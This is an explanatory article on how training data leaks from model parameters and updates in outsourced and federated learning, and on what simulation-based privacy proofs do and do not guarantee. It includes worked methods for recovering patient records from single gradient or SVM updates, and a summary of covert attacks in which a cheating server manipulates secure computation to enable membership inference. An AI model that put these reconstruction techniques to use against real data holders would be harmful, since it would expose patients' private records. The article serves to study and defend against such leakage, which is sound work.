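# Training data leakage from model parameters and updates in outsourced machine learning, and what simulation-based privacy proofs guarantee

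## Who sees what when model training is outsourced

In outsourced machine learning, data holders let another party train a model on their data without handing it over in readable form. For example, a company with no patient records may want a model that estimates from a few measurements whether a patient has a certain disease. Several clinics have such records, but the law forbids them to share readable copies, or they choose not to out of caution. Researchers have built many systems for such cases, and the systems differ considerably in who can see what.

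Each clinic is a data owner, and the company is the model demander. The company wants the model's parameters, a list of numbers written θ, which training adjusts until the model's guesses come close to the recorded answers. Because θ is computed from the patients' records, it contains some information about them. How much a party can learn about a patient depends on what it sees, including θ, and when.

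The United Nations' *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) sorts the participants into input parties, who supply data; computing parties, who compute on it; and result parties, who receive the result. One organisation often holds two of these roles. A company that both computes and receives the result usually sees more than one that only receives it.

### A single step of training

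The simplest models predict by multiplying each measurement by a parameter and adding up the products, which is linear regression. Trainers usually find good parameters by stochastic gradient descent. The program starts from random values or zeros, picks a record, compares the prediction with the true answer and shifts each parameter slightly in whichever direction shrinks the error. For a record with measurements x₁, x₂ and so on, and a known answer y, Mohassel and Zhang, in *SecureML*, give this rule (with θ here in place of their symbol):

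θⱼ ← θⱼ − α (x·θ − y) xⱼ

x·θ is the prediction, so the bracket holds the error. Multiplying the error by each measurement gives the gradient, the vector that shows how the training error changes with each parameter. The trainer picks a small number α, the learning rate, to set the size of the step, and the resulting change in θ is the update.

Suppose a patient's age and weight, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are 0.6 and 0.8, and the patient has the disease, so y = 1. If θ is (0.5, 0.5) and α is 0.1, the prediction is 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 and the error is −0.30. The gradient is then (−0.18, −0.24) and the update is (0.018, 0.024), so θ becomes (0.518, 0.524).

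The two numbers in the update are in the ratio 3 to 4, the same as the patient's age and weight. The ratios match at every such step because the rule multiplies the whole record by a single factor. Anyone who sees θ before and after the step can therefore recover the record up to scale. If they also know α and that the patient had the disease, a short calculation narrows the record to two candidates, the correct (0.6, 0.8) and an incorrect one at roughly (0.26, 0.34).

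In practice, trainers average the gradient over a small batch of records, typically 2 to 200 according to Mohassel and Zhang, so the change in θ combines the contributions of every record in the batch. Training a neural network uses the same step with a longer formula for the gradient.

### Where the computing happens

In the oldest outsourcing setting, one data owner uses one cloud. The owner can protect its data with homomorphic encryption, which lets the cloud compute on the data without decrypting it. Given encryptions of two numbers, anyone can compute an encryption of their sum without the decryption key, and fully homomorphic schemes allow the same for their product. Training also needs functions that are neither sums nor products, which programmers approximate with polynomials.

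*HETAL* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes outsourced training on encrypted data for an owner without machine-learning expertise. The owner runs its data through a publicly available model, which turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers called features, and encrypts the features. Unencrypted features would reveal a lot about the data. The paper cites earlier work that recovered 50 to 70% of a text's original words from its features. The server then trains the model's last layer on ciphertexts. After each pass through the data, it sends the owner encrypted scores on some held-out examples. The owner decrypts them and tells the server to stop once they no longer improve, then receives the encrypted parameters and decrypts them. The server sees ciphertexts and the stop signal. Training took between 567 and 3,442 seconds on five standard datasets and reduced accuracy by at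 most 0.5%. One weakness is that the service provider may well have supplied the owner's software, so somebody has to check it.

In *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe training in which the owner sends encrypted data once and gets back an encrypted final model, with no exchanges in between. They also sketch a version for several owners, which would suit the clinics. Each owner encrypts under its own key, and they all decrypt the result together.

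A clinic can also split its data between two servers that belong to different organisations. This is a case of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The clinic splits each number by secret sharing. To share the number 42, working modulo 100, it picks a random number, say 87, and sends it to one server, then sends 42 − 87, which is 55 modulo 100, to the other. Each share on its own is random, but together they add up to 42 modulo 100. The servers can add shared numbers without talking to each other, but they have to exchange masked values to multiply them.

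In SecureML the parameters also stay in shares from the start of training until the servers combine the two halves at the end. Mohassel and Zhang trained a logistic regression, a close relative of the linear model above, on 60,000 records with 784 features in 29 seconds. A small neural network took 21,000 seconds, nearly six hours. The protection depends on the two servers not colluding. Sharma and Chen (2020), in their survey *Confidential Machine Learning on Untrusted Platforms*, note that collusion directly exposes both the training data and the model. Cryptography does not enforce this assumption, which rests on the hope that the two organisations have reason to keep apart.

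The company in the clinic example might prefer to do the training itself, without a cloud or second server. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Training in IoT Aggregation Scenarios* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes such a system, called Heda. The demander, which is the company's role here, receives the records encrypted under the owners' keys and keeps θ in the clear. It therefore sees θ after every training step, while the owners never learn it.

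Federated learning turns the traffic around: the data stay put and the updates travel. In the version that Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, describe, a server sends the current θ to the owners. Each owner trains on its own records for a while, usually over many batches, and sends back its own version of the parameters. The server then takes a weighted average:

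θ ← Σ (n_c / n) θ_c

Here n_c is the number of records that owner c holds, and n is the total over the owners taking part in that round. Clinics with 100, 300 and 600 records would get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The process repeats until the model is good enough. The owners may be a few large institutions that each hold many people's data, or many phones that each send updates from one person's data. Yıldırım and colleagues expect privacy to be harder to protect with phones.

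In plain federated learning, the server can read every owner's contribution in every round. Secure aggregation lets it learn only the sum. Suppose three clinics want to send 5, 2 and −1. Each pair agrees on a random mask, which one clinic adds and the other subtracts. With masks of 40, 8 and 17, the server might receive 53, −21 and −26. It learns nothing from any one of these numbers, but they still add up to 6. The server still sees the sum in every round, and *HE-OFT* (2026) cites work by Kerkouche and colleagues and by So and colleagues showing that these sums leak information across rounds. This could happen, for example, if a clinic sits out a round and the others' updates barely change, because the difference between the two sums is then close to that clinic's own update.

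The model itself can also be kept encrypted during federated training, so that neither the server nor the owners see the parameters until training is over. *HADES* (2026) credits a system called POSEIDON with doing this first for neural networks. Yıldırım and colleagues explain the drawback that nobody can look at the model to decide when to stop training, or notice that one participant's bad data is degrading it.

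The remaining arrangement relies on hardware enclaves, regions of a processor that the chip isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. *Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) trained models inside Intel's enclaves for customers of a commercial training service. The service provider wanted to keep its model design secret, so customers could not inspect the code that would handle their data. Chiron therefore ran that code in a sandbox, a confined environment that stops it from sending anything out. The customer can query the model but never receives θ. Both sides have to trust the chip, the service that verifies the enclave, and the sandbox. The design also has the known weaknesses of Intel's enclaves, such as leaks through the timing of memory access.

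| Arrangement | What a data owner sees | What the computing side sees | Who holds θ in the clear, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, encrypted data in a cloud (Lee and colleagues) | Its own data; validation scores after each pass; final θ | Ciphertexts and a stop signal | The owner, at the end |
| Data split between two servers (Mohassel and Zhang) | Its own data; the final result | Random-looking shares; the size of the dataset; which rows go into each batch | Whoever receives both halves, at the end |
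| Demander trains on encrypted records (Zhu and colleagues) | Its own data; some masked intermediate values; never θ | Encrypted records; θ itself | The demander, after every step |
| Plain federated learning (Yıldırım and colleagues) | Its own data; the shared θ | Each owner's contribution | Server and owners, every round |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation (*HE-OFT*) | Its own data; the shared θ | Only the sum of contributions | Server and owners, every round |
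| Training in an enclave (Hunt and colleagues) | Its own data; answers to its queries | Nothing of the data, side channels aside | Nobody outside the enclave |

### Final parameters or the whole trajectory

Some parties in the table receive θ once, when training ends. Others collect it after every step or round, and so hold the training trajectory, the whole sequence of parameter values. In one test, Zhu and colleagues trained on 699 records with nine attributes each, or 6,291 values, for up to 1,000 steps. The finished linear model has about nine numbers, while a demander who records θ after every step has about 9,000. These counts alone don't amount to an attack, but the two-feature example above needed θ from before and after a single step, and a party that receives only the final θ never has that pair.

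In federated learning, the server sees one value of θ per round. Each round may cover many local steps, so the server gets a coarser trajectory than a demander who runs every step itself. It also sees each owner's contribution separately, unless secure aggregation hides it.

### General patterns and particular people

The company learns some things that everyone agreed it should learn. If the model shows that the disease becomes more common with age and weight, the company can use θ to guess that a heavy seventy-year-old who has never visited any of the clinics is at risk. No clinic has leaked anything about this person, and the guess would have been much the same without any particular patient's record. Privacy here concerns what the company can find out about patients as a result of their records being used in training.

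NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the usual names for such findings in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a given record was in the training set. If the training set is a study of patients with a rare disease, this reveals the person's diagnosis. In reconstruction, the attacker recovers training records, exactly or approximately, as with the age and weight in the example above.

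Property inference is harder to classify. The attacker learns a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of women among a clinic's patients. This fact is in a sense a general pattern, and it exposes no single patient, but the clinic didn't agree to reveal it and may have business reasons to keep it private.

### Input privacy and output privacy

People who design these systems distinguish input privacy from output privacy. Input privacy protects the data while the computation runs. The United Nations handbook defines it to mean that the computing party can neither read nor derive the inputs, nor see intermediate values, except those that the parties have chosen to disclose. Output privacy limits what the result reveals about the data. In the handbook's example of a statistical model, input privacy covers what the messages exchanged during the computation give away, and output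 privacy covers what someone can recover from the published model. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, compare this to a letter, whose envelope keeps the postal service from reading it but doesn't stop the recipient from deducing things the writer wanted to keep private.

Homomorphic encryption, secure multiparty computation and secure aggregation protect the inputs to a computation, but they don't limit what its output reveals. The handbook defines multiparty computation as computation in which no participant learns anything about the others' inputs, with a footnote that adds "Other than what can be inferred solely from the function's output." Zhou and colleagues note that their encrypted training does not prevent leakage once the owner decrypts the model and uses it. For output privacy they turn to differential privacy, which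 bounds how much any single record can change the distribution of the result.

Whether the missing half matters depends on who receives θ. A single owner who gets back a model trained on its own data learns nothing it could not already know, though others might learn about the data if the owner passes the model on. In the clinic example, the company that receives θ is an outsider and can study the parameters freely. Sharma and Chen found that most work on confidential training assumes that whoever consumes the data and the model can be trusted, which fits the single owner much better than the company. More recent work often offers the same kind of guarantee. *Client-Aided Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, by Miao, Shi and colleagues, describes the field's aim as training on private data without revealing anything beyond the final model.

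The handbook's definition of input privacy makes an exception for values that the parties have chosen to disclose. Whether a demander who sees θ at every step breaches input privacy therefore depends on whether the agreed output is only the final θ or the whole trajectory. Papers in this field usually prove privacy by simulation, which means showing that whatever a party saw could have been produced from its own input and output alone. Such a proof doesn't limit what the output specified by the designers can itself reveal.

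## What a simulation proof shows, and what it leaves open

Cryptographers first used simulation to define secure encryption. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains that encryption is secure if an attacker without the ciphertext can find out roughly as much about the message as an attacker who has it. The definition can't require that an attacker with the ciphertext know nothing about the message, because the attacker may already know a good deal, for example that it is in English.

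### Encryption, where an outsider should learn nothing

Write X for the message, E(X) for its ciphertext, |X| for its length, h(X) for whatever the attacker already knows about it, and f(X) for the fact the attacker is after. An encryption scheme has semantic security if, for every efficient attacker A, there is an efficient A′ that never receives the ciphertext and does nearly as well:

Pr[A(E(X), |X|, h(X)) = f(X)] < Pr[A′(|X|, h(X)) = f(X)] + 1/p(n)

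Here n is the security parameter, which in practice sets the key length, and p can be any polynomial. The inequality must hold for every p once n is large enough, so any advantage gained from seeing the ciphertext must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power of n. Cryptographers call such a quantity negligible.

Suppose a clinic encrypts a patient's record, and the attacker knows that 30% of the clinic's patients have the disease. An attacker who always guesses "healthy" is right 70% of the time without seeing the ciphertext. If the scheme is semantically secure, the ciphertext can raise that figure only by a negligible amount. Both A and A′ receive the length of the message, because encryption does not hide it. Whoever stores the clinic's encrypted files can therefore estimate how many patients it has.

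To prove that a scheme meets the definition, we build A′ from A. A′ has no ciphertext, so it simulates one by picking a key and encrypting a string of zeros as long as the message. It then runs A on the result and returns A's answer. If A did noticeably better on the real ciphertext than on the fake, we could use A to tell an encryption of X from an encryption of zeros, which a sound scheme makes impossible. So A′ does about as well as A without the real ciphertext.

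### The definition for two parties

An outsider who intercepts a ciphertext should learn nothing, but a party to a joint computation should learn its result. The definition for joint computation therefore starts from a functionality, the exact specification of which party receives which output. For two parties with inputs x and y, it is a pair:

f(x, y) = (f₁(x, y), f₂(x, y))

Party 1 should receive f₁(x, y) and party 2 should receive f₂(x, y), though either output may be empty. For example, if a single clinic holds the records x and the company has no data, f₁ is empty and f₂ is θ.

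The parties compute f by exchanging messages according to a protocol. Party 1's view is everything it sees in the process, namely its input x, its random choices r and the messages m₁ to m_t that it receives:

view₁(x, y) = (x, r, m₁, …, m_t)

The protocol protects party 2's input if there is an efficient algorithm S₁, the simulator, that can imitate this view from party 1's input and output alone, whatever x and y are:

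S₁(x, f₁(x, y)) ≈ view₁(x, y)

A simulator S₂ has to do the same for party 2. The sign ≈ stands for computational indistinguishability, which means that if any efficient algorithm D receives either the imitation or the real view and answers 0 or 1, its probability of answering 1 differs by at most a negligible amount between the two cases. Lindell's definition also requires that the parties end up with the correct outputs, except with negligible probability, and it assumes that both are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the protocol but study everything they see.

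Some protocols give a stronger guarantee. In *Preliminaries and Definitions*, lecture notes for a university course on secure computation, Heath (2026) calls security perfect when the imitation and the real view have exactly the same distribution, and statistical when the distributions differ by a negligible amount. In both cases, extra computing power doesn't help an attacker.

The simulator matters because party 1 could run it itself, using only its own input and output. Party 1 could work out anything from the simulated messages that it can work out from the real ones, so the real messages reveal nothing beyond what its input and output already give away. But because the simulator is given the output, the definition still permits a protocol to reveal anything that follows from the output.

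### Adding three and seven

Suppose party 1 holds 3, party 2 holds 7, and both should receive the sum, 10. Party 1 can subtract its own number from the sum to get party 2's, however carefully the protocol hides the inputs during the computation.

If two parties compute a sum by sending each other their numbers, the protocol hides nothing but is still perfectly secure. Party 1's view is (3, 7). The simulator receives party 1's input, 3, and the sum, 10, subtracts to get 7, and outputs (3, 7), which is identical to the real view. Heath proves the same for two parties who compute the exclusive-or of two bits. *Course Introduction* (Heath, 2026) explains that a party that agrees to compute this function has implicitly agreed that the other may learn its input.

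Heath also tries a simulator that ignores the output and prints a random value in place of the other party's input. This fails because inputs aren't random, and the imitation has to be convincing for every possible pair of inputs. When Party 2 holds 7, D only needs to check whether the number in the view is 7.

With three parties, sending the numbers openly is no longer secure. Suppose they hold 3, 2 and 5. Party 1 can still work out from the sum that the other two numbers add up to 7, but it shouldn't learn what each number is. If everyone announces their number, party 1's view contains 2 and 5. A simulator given only party 1's input, 3, and the sum, 10, can't determine whether to output 2 and 5 or another pair that adds up to 7, such as 4 and 3.

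Heath's notes contain a protocol that does work. Party 1 picks a random mask between 0 and 2⁶⁰, say 500,000 to keep the numbers short. It adds its input, 3, and sends 500,003 to party 2. Party 2 adds 2 and sends 500,005 to party 3, who adds 5 and sends 500,010 back to party 1. Party 1 subtracts the mask and announces the sum, 10. The simulator for party 2 outputs a random number from the same range, followed by the announced sum. If the inputs lie between 0 and 99, no test can distinguish the simulated number from the real message with an advantage of more than one in ten quadrillion.

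A company that receives θ is in the same position as party 1 with its 10. If someone can derive a patient's record from θ, the simulator can derive it too, so the proof still holds. If the company's specified output were the complete set of patient records, the protocol in which the clinics send the company their files would be perfectly secure.

### When the output is random

Training usually involves chance, since the program picks random batches of records and may start from random parameters, and some systems add random noise to the result. A simulation proof for such a functionality must do more than compare each party's view with its imitation separately.

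In Lindell's example, two parties pool their lists, and each should then receive its own independent random sample from the pool. A faulty protocol gives both parties the same sample. Each party still sees one random sample, as it should, and a simulator given that sample as the party's output can easily build the rest of the party's view. The protocol therefore passes the separate comparison, even though party 1 knows exactly what party 2 received.

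The remedy is to compare the view together with the outputs of both parties:

(S₁(x, f₁(x, y)), f(x, y)) ≈ (view₁(x, y), output(x, y))

On the left, f₁(x, y) has to come from the same random draw as f(x, y). With this requirement, the left side in Lindell's example contains two independent samples and the right side contains the same sample twice, so D can easily tell the two sides apart. *Oblivious Transfer Continued; Randomized Functionalities* (Heath, 2025) gives a similar case, in which party A should receive a random key and party B should receive only the result of applying that key to its own input. If A sends B the key, the separate comparison still succeeds, because the simulator can make up its own random key.

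The same gap could do damage in training. Suppose two clinics hold 3 and 7, and a company should receive their sum with random noise added, while the clinics receive nothing. In a careless protocol, the first clinic draws the noise, say 2, and the company receives 12. A simulator for the first clinic can draw its own noise, perhaps −1, which on its own looks as genuine as 2. But if the company publishes the 12, the first clinic can subtract the noise and its own 3 to get the other clinic's 7. This protocol fails the joint comparison, because noise of 2 is consistent with the company's 12 and noise of −1 isn't.

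Random batches raise the same problem. If the specification keeps the choice of records secret but the protocol shows it to one clinic, the protocol still passes the separate comparison, because the simulator can pick a random batch itself. It fails the joint comparison, because the batch shown to the clinic is the one that produced θ, and the simulator has no access to that choice. This secrecy matters because someone who knows which records went into a batch can attribute the resulting change in θ to those few patients.

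### Building training out of smaller protocols

A training run consists of many additions, multiplications and comparisons, and writing a single simulator for all of them would be impractical. Lindell describes how to divide the proof into parts. One first proves the training protocol secure assuming a trusted helper that does a small task, such as a single multiplication, by taking the parties' inputs and returning the results. One then replaces every call to the helper with a real protocol that has its own simulation proof. A composition theorem guarantees that the whole protocol remains secure. The theorem Lindell states covers sub-protocols that run one after another; overlapping runs need separate treatment.

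The helper's replies become part of the parties' views, so the simulator for the whole training run has to imitate them. This is easy if each party gets back only a random-looking share, because the simulator can generate random numbers. If a party receives an intermediate value in the clear, the simulator has to produce that value from the party's input and final output. It usually can't, so the designers have to add the value to the list of outputs.

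The clinic example shows why. One step on an ill patient with measurements (0.6, 0.8) moved θ from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.518, 0.524). The next step uses a healthy patient with measurements (0.2, 0.4). The table compares this run with one on two other patients.

| Patients, in order | θ after the first step | θ after the second step |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), ill; then (0.2, 0.4), healthy | (0.518, 0.524) | (0.512, 0.511) |
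| (0.4, 0.2), ill; then about (0.52, 0.08), healthy | (0.528, 0.514) | (0.512, 0.511) |

Both runs end at the same θ, (0.512, 0.511). Suppose the specification gives the company only this final θ, but the protocol shows it θ after each step. The simulator would then receive the same input for both runs but would have to output (0.518, 0.524) for one and (0.528, 0.514) for the other. No simulator can do that, so no proof exists. If the designers instead specify that the company receives θ after every step, the simulator gets the intermediate θ as well as the final one and copies both into the imitation, so the same protocol has a valid proof.

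The difference is large for the patients. From the final θ alone, the company can't tell which of the two pairs produced it, and many other pairs would also fit. If it also has the intermediate θ, it can compute the change in each step, which is proportional to one patient's measurements.

Real systems use both specifications. In SecureML, the two servers keep θ in shares until the end, so whoever receives the result gets only the final θ. *PrivFL* (Mandal and Gong, 2020) uses the other specification for a server that trains linear and logistic regression models on data held by mobile phones. Mandal and Gong noticed that a single user's gradient can expose that user's data. By their formulas, the gradient for one record consists of the error e followed by e·x₁, e·x₂ and so on, so dividing by the first entry yields the record. PrivFL therefore splits each user's gradient into two random shares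 and lets the server reconstruct only ω, the total over all users, which the server uses to update θ. Mandal and Gong give simulation proofs for semi-honest users, a semi-honest server, and a server that works together with some of the users. All of these proofs allow the server to learn ω in every round. Since ω determines the change in θ, the server learns the whole trajectory of θ, and the proofs set no limit on what it can infer from that. Heda, in which the demander also sees θ after every step, has a simulation proof too.

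Designers sometimes add other items to the outputs to save computing time. Sharma and Chen describe training schemes that leave the labels unencrypted on the assumption that they give an attacker little extra information, and warn that this may be false for some applications. In the clinic example, the label is the diagnosis. A specification can also omit something by accident. Some homomorphic encryption schemes return results with small errors that can expose the decryption key, and a proof about the exact result doesn't cover those errors.

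One has to read the functionality to know what a proof guarantees, because two papers can both prove that "nothing leaks beyond the output" for protocols that give data owners very different protection.

### How much a permitted output gives away

Simulation proofs don't measure how much an output reveals. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022) measured this disclosure for one simple function, the average salary, in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*. Surveys of the gender pay gap in the Boston area used secure computation to compute average salaries from 2015 to 2017. The surveys' designers recommended at least five contributors but didn't calculate how much protection five would give.

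When everyone knows the number of participants, the average gives the same information as the sum. Baccarini and colleagues divide the participants into attackers, a target, and spectators, who are everyone else. Whatever numbers the attackers put in, they can subtract them from the sum and learn the total of the target's and spectators' salaries.

The study measures the attackers' uncertainty about the target's salary as entropy, in bits. Eight equally likely values, for instance, amount to 3 bits. The question is how many bits the attackers gain by seeing the sum. If salaries follow a normal distribution and there are n spectators, the answer for one target is

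½ log₂((n + 1)/n)

With no spectators, the sum reveals the target's salary, as with 3 and 7. One spectator limits the loss to half a bit, five to 0.13 bits, and 24 to 0.03 bits. For an initial uncertainty of about 3 bits, Baccarini and colleagues found that five spectators keep the loss below 5% and 24 keep it below 1%. They got the same two spectator counts with a uniform distribution, a Poisson distribution, and a log-normal distribution fitted to real salaries.

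The percentages depend on the initial uncertainty, and so on how finely salaries are measured and how widely they vary. With a more spread-out normal distribution, 3 and 13 spectators were enough, although the loss in bits stayed the same. All these figures are averages over possible salaries. In a small example with numbers from 0 to 15, values near either end had less protection than those in the middle, so the highest earner may be less protected than the averages suggest.

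Baccarini and colleagues also ran the computation twice with unchanged salaries and different sets of participants. With ten spectators per run, half of whom took part in both, the second run revealed an additional 31% of what the first had revealed about the target's salary, whether or not the target took part again. When 60% of the spectators overlapped, the figure was 52% for a target who stayed out of the second run and 24% for one who took part in both. When 40% overlapped, it was 18% for a target who stayed out and 40% for one who took part in both. To allow for overlaps in this range, the study raises its recommended numbers of spectators from 5 to 7 and from 24 to 33.

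In the worst case, the second run includes all the same spectators except the target, so the two sums differ by exactly the target's salary. This can happen even if both runs use a protocol with a valid simulation proof, because each proof covers only one run and its output. Skipping the second run doesn't protect the target, who has no say over whether it takes place.

These figures don't apply to model training, where each record's contribution changes with θ. But a party that sees the trajectory still receives a long series of results computed from the same records, and the company in the two-patient example isolates each patient by subtracting one result from the next.

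### Parties that pool what they see, or cheat

A proof that covers each party separately may not cover two of them working together. Imagine the masked sum with five parties instead of three. The neighbours on either side of party 2 can compare the 500,003 that one sent with the 500,005 that the other received, and they get party 2's number. They should only have learned the total of the three numbers that aren't theirs. (In the three-party version the trick gains them nothing, since any two parties can work out the third number from the sum.)

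Heath's general definition requires a simulator for every group of parties that might pool their views, and gives that simulator the inputs and outputs of the whole group. Checking only the largest groups isn't enough. Suppose three parties compute the sum of their numbers by openly announcing them. Every pair passes the test, since the pair could have computed the third number from the sum anyway, but a single party learns both of the other numbers when it should learn only their sum. In practice, designers prove security for groups up to some limit, and the proof gives no guarantee against larger ones. PrivFL's aggregation step, for example, withstands coalitions of users up to a threshold that the designers set.

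Most proofs also assume that attackers have limited computing power. One common building block is oblivious transfer, in which a receiver gets one of a sender's two messages without the sender finding out which. Two servers can use it to prepare multiplications on shared data. In the version that Heath presents, the receiver sends two public keys but knows the secret key for only one. The sender encrypts one message under each key, and the receiver can decrypt only one of them. The receiver's choice is perfectly hidden, because the two keys look alike even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. The other message is safe only as long as the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem remains hard to solve. Cryptographers believe it is hard for ordinary computers, but a large quantum computer could solve it. A receiver who stores the unread ciphertext today might be able to decrypt it once such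 a computer exists, which matters for medical records that should stay private for decades.

The same protocol protects the sender's privacy only if the receiver behaves honestly. A receiver who cheats can generate both keys properly, keep both secret keys and read both messages without the sender noticing. Lindell points out this weakness in a closely related protocol, and adds that a party can completely break some semi-honest protocols merely by choosing its random numbers in a non-random way.

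Semi-honest security is still useful. Lindell considers it sufficient for parties who basically trust each other and want to be sure that no record of their data remains elsewhere. Heath gives the example of a company that behaves honestly during the computation and suffers a data breach years later. Anyone who obtains the company's logs will learn nothing about the other party's input beyond what the output reveals. According to Sharma and Chen, most work on confidential training assumes semi-honest parties.

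*Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) tests an argument often made for this choice in model training, that established companies wouldn't risk cheating because the model would come out visibly worse and they would lose their reputation. In nearly all semi-honest protocols, a cheating server can add a number of its choice to the result of a multiplication, even though it can't see the factors or the result. The researchers used such additions to inflate the gradient of a single record and push the model towards a fixed answer for it. The effect resembles training on a mislabelled record, and such records are easier to detect in a finished model.

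Jagielski and colleagues then tested membership inference. For a logistic regression on Texas, a standard dataset, an attacker who wrongly accuses only 0.1% of non-members could identify 3.0% of the members after honest training and 76.0% after the manipulation. The manipulation often reduced accuracy only slightly, by at most 2% for models trained on pictures of clothing, but by 8% on average for a neural network on another dataset. A cruder version multiplied the gradient of one picture in the last batch by 10,000. This let them recover the picture from the finished parameters with an average pixel error of 1.7% of the full range for logistic regression and 3.6% for a neural network. It also ruined the model, so the victims would certainly notice that something had gone wrong. To target a particular record, the attacker has to know the order in which the protocol processes the data. They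 ran all these experiments on unencrypted data in a simulator that reproduces the steps of the protocols, not in a live deployment.

Stronger protocols protect against parties who deviate arbitrarily from the instructions. The proofs for these protocols compare the real run with an ideal one, in which a trusted third party collects the inputs and hands out the results, and show that a cheating party can do no more harm in the real run than in the ideal one. Under such a protocol, the server in the attack above could not shift the result of a multiplication without the others noticing.

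Even in the ideal run, Heath (2025) notes in *Malicious Security*, a cheating party can still choose its input carefully and draw conclusions from the output. In the usual two-party version, it can also stop as soon as it has its result, leaving the honest party with nothing. A company that contributes records could select them to make θ reveal more about everyone else's. Sharma and Chen say an active attacker might insert crafted records, and they also mention an attacker who runs the training on one individual's data and draws conclusions about that person from the model. If the specification allows such a run, the protocol can work exactly as designed and still produce a θ that describes that one person.

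## Can trained parameters be treated as a ciphertext?

In Heda, the company trains on the clinics' encrypted records and sees θ in the clear after every step. A proof that the clinics' data stay private therefore has to deal with a company that studies θ and works backwards. Zhu and colleagues do this in a few lines, which they repeat with small changes for each of the three kinds of model that Heda trains. They regard θ and its update as a ciphertext and the training records as the hidden message. Inferring records from θ is then, in their words, "a ciphertext-only attack with perfectly secret", and they write

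Pr[M = x | C = θ] = Pr[M = x]

Here M is the message, C is the ciphertext and x is a training record. The equation means that seeing θ doesn't change the probability the company should assign to any record. If it were true, a company could watch the whole training trajectory and learn nothing about the patients, and the clinics wouldn't need output privacy.

### Two terms from cryptography

Zhu and colleagues take both terms from a standard textbook and define them correctly. A ciphertext-only attack tries to learn about a message from its encrypted form alone. The name describes what the attacker has, not whether the attack succeeds. In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker also has some messages together with their ciphertexts, and in a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can have messages of their choice encrypted. A ciphertext-only attacker has the least information of the three, so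 resisting such an attack is the minimum requirement for a cipher.

In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) argue that security against attackers who see only the ciphertext is too weak a requirement. NeuraCrypt encodes medical images by passing them through a secret, randomly generated neural network, so that outsiders can train on the results. Given the original images and their shuffled encodings, Carlini and colleagues matched all 14,643 pairs in the developers' public challenge. The developers replied that a real attacker wouldn't have the originals. Carlini and colleagues answered that cryptographers have considered the ciphertext-only setting unrealistic for decades, because attackers usually find some matching pairs. Here, an attacker could get one by having a scan at the hospital. So even if θ were a ciphertext, assuming that attackers see only θ would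 give little reassurance.

Perfect secrecy, by contrast, is a property of an encryption scheme. It requires that Pr[M = m | C = c] = Pr[M = m] for every message m, every ciphertext c that can occur, and every probability distribution over the messages. The secret sharing from earlier has this property. When a clinic hides 42 as 55 by subtracting the random number 87 modulo 100, the 87 is the key and the 55 is the ciphertext. An attacker who sees only the 55 knows that the message is 55 plus the key, modulo 100, but all 100 keys are equally likely, so every message from 0 to 99 remains as likely as it was before the attacker saw the 55.

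This works because the clinic picks the key at random, keeps it secret, uses it once, and has as many possible keys as there are possible messages. With only ten possible keys, an attacker could try them all and narrow the message to ten candidates.

### No key and no encryption step

In Heda, the clinics encrypt their records and the company computes on the ciphertexts, but the company gets θ in plaintext at the end of each step. The rule that computes the new θ from the old θ and a record is public, and the company knows every quantity in it except the record.

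Zhu and colleagues apply the same argument to something simpler than a model. In Heda's protocol for adding up the owners' numbers, all owners but two may collude with the company, which lets them work out the sum of the two remaining numbers. The proof treats this sum as a ciphertext and asserts that observing it has no effect on what the colluders know. Suppose each number is one patient's diagnosis, 1 for ill and 0 for healthy, and each patient has a 30% chance of being ill. If the sum is 2, both are certainly ill. If it is 0, both are healthy, and if it is 1, each has a 50% chance. None of these is 30%. (The protocol may still be secure in the simulation sense, since the company is entitled to the total and the colluders can subtract their own numbers from it. But that is a different argument.)

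A trained model cannot satisfy the equation and still do what it was trained to do. Zhu and colleagues report an accuracy of about 96% for each of their three models on a medical dataset with 699 records. Suppose somebody reversed every label in that dataset before training. Perfect secrecy has to hold for every message, so training would have to produce each possible θ with the same probability as before. But a θ that classifies about 96% of the original records correctly classifies only about 4% of the relabelled ones correctly. Averaged over the two versions of the dataset, a model that is independent of its training data is therefore right half the time, the same as random guessing.

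The company in Heda sees the updates as well as θ, and a single update can be enough to recover a record exactly. This is a risk even if θ reflects the dataset as a whole without revealing anything about any one patient, which is roughly what people hope for from a trained model. The equation could be read as making only that narrower claim, since x stands for a single record.

### Reading a record out of an update

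One of Heda's three models is a support vector machine (SVM), which sorts records into two classes labelled +1 and −1. It first appends a 1 to each record x, giving x̂, so that one parameter can serve as a constant. It then tries to find a θ for which y(θ·x̂) is at least 1 for every record, where y is the record's label. A record that falls short of 1 violates the margin. For one record, Heda's update is

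θ′ = θ − λ(αθ − αy·x̂) if the record violates the margin

θ′ = θ − λαθ if it doesn't

Here λ is the learning rate, and α is a constant that keeps the parameters from growing too large. The company knows both, and only their product λα matters.

Suppose λα is 0.05, θ is (0.20, 0.10, 0.30), and the company trains on an ill patient with x = (0.7, 0.4) and y = +1. Then y(θ·x̂) is 0.14 + 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.48. That is less than 1, so the upper rule applies. It shrinks θ to 0.95θ and adds 0.05 times the record, so θ′ is (0.225, 0.115, 0.335). The company can undo this with a subtraction and a division:

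(θ′ − 0.95θ) / 0.05 = (0.7, 0.4, 1)

The first two numbers are the patient's measurements. The third is the appended 1 multiplied by the label, so it reveals the diagnosis. For a healthy patient with the same measurements, the result would be (−0.7, −0.4, −1), and the company would only have to flip the signs to recover the measurements. The patient's data is easier to recover from the SVM than from the linear regression at the start, because the appended 1 fixes the scale.

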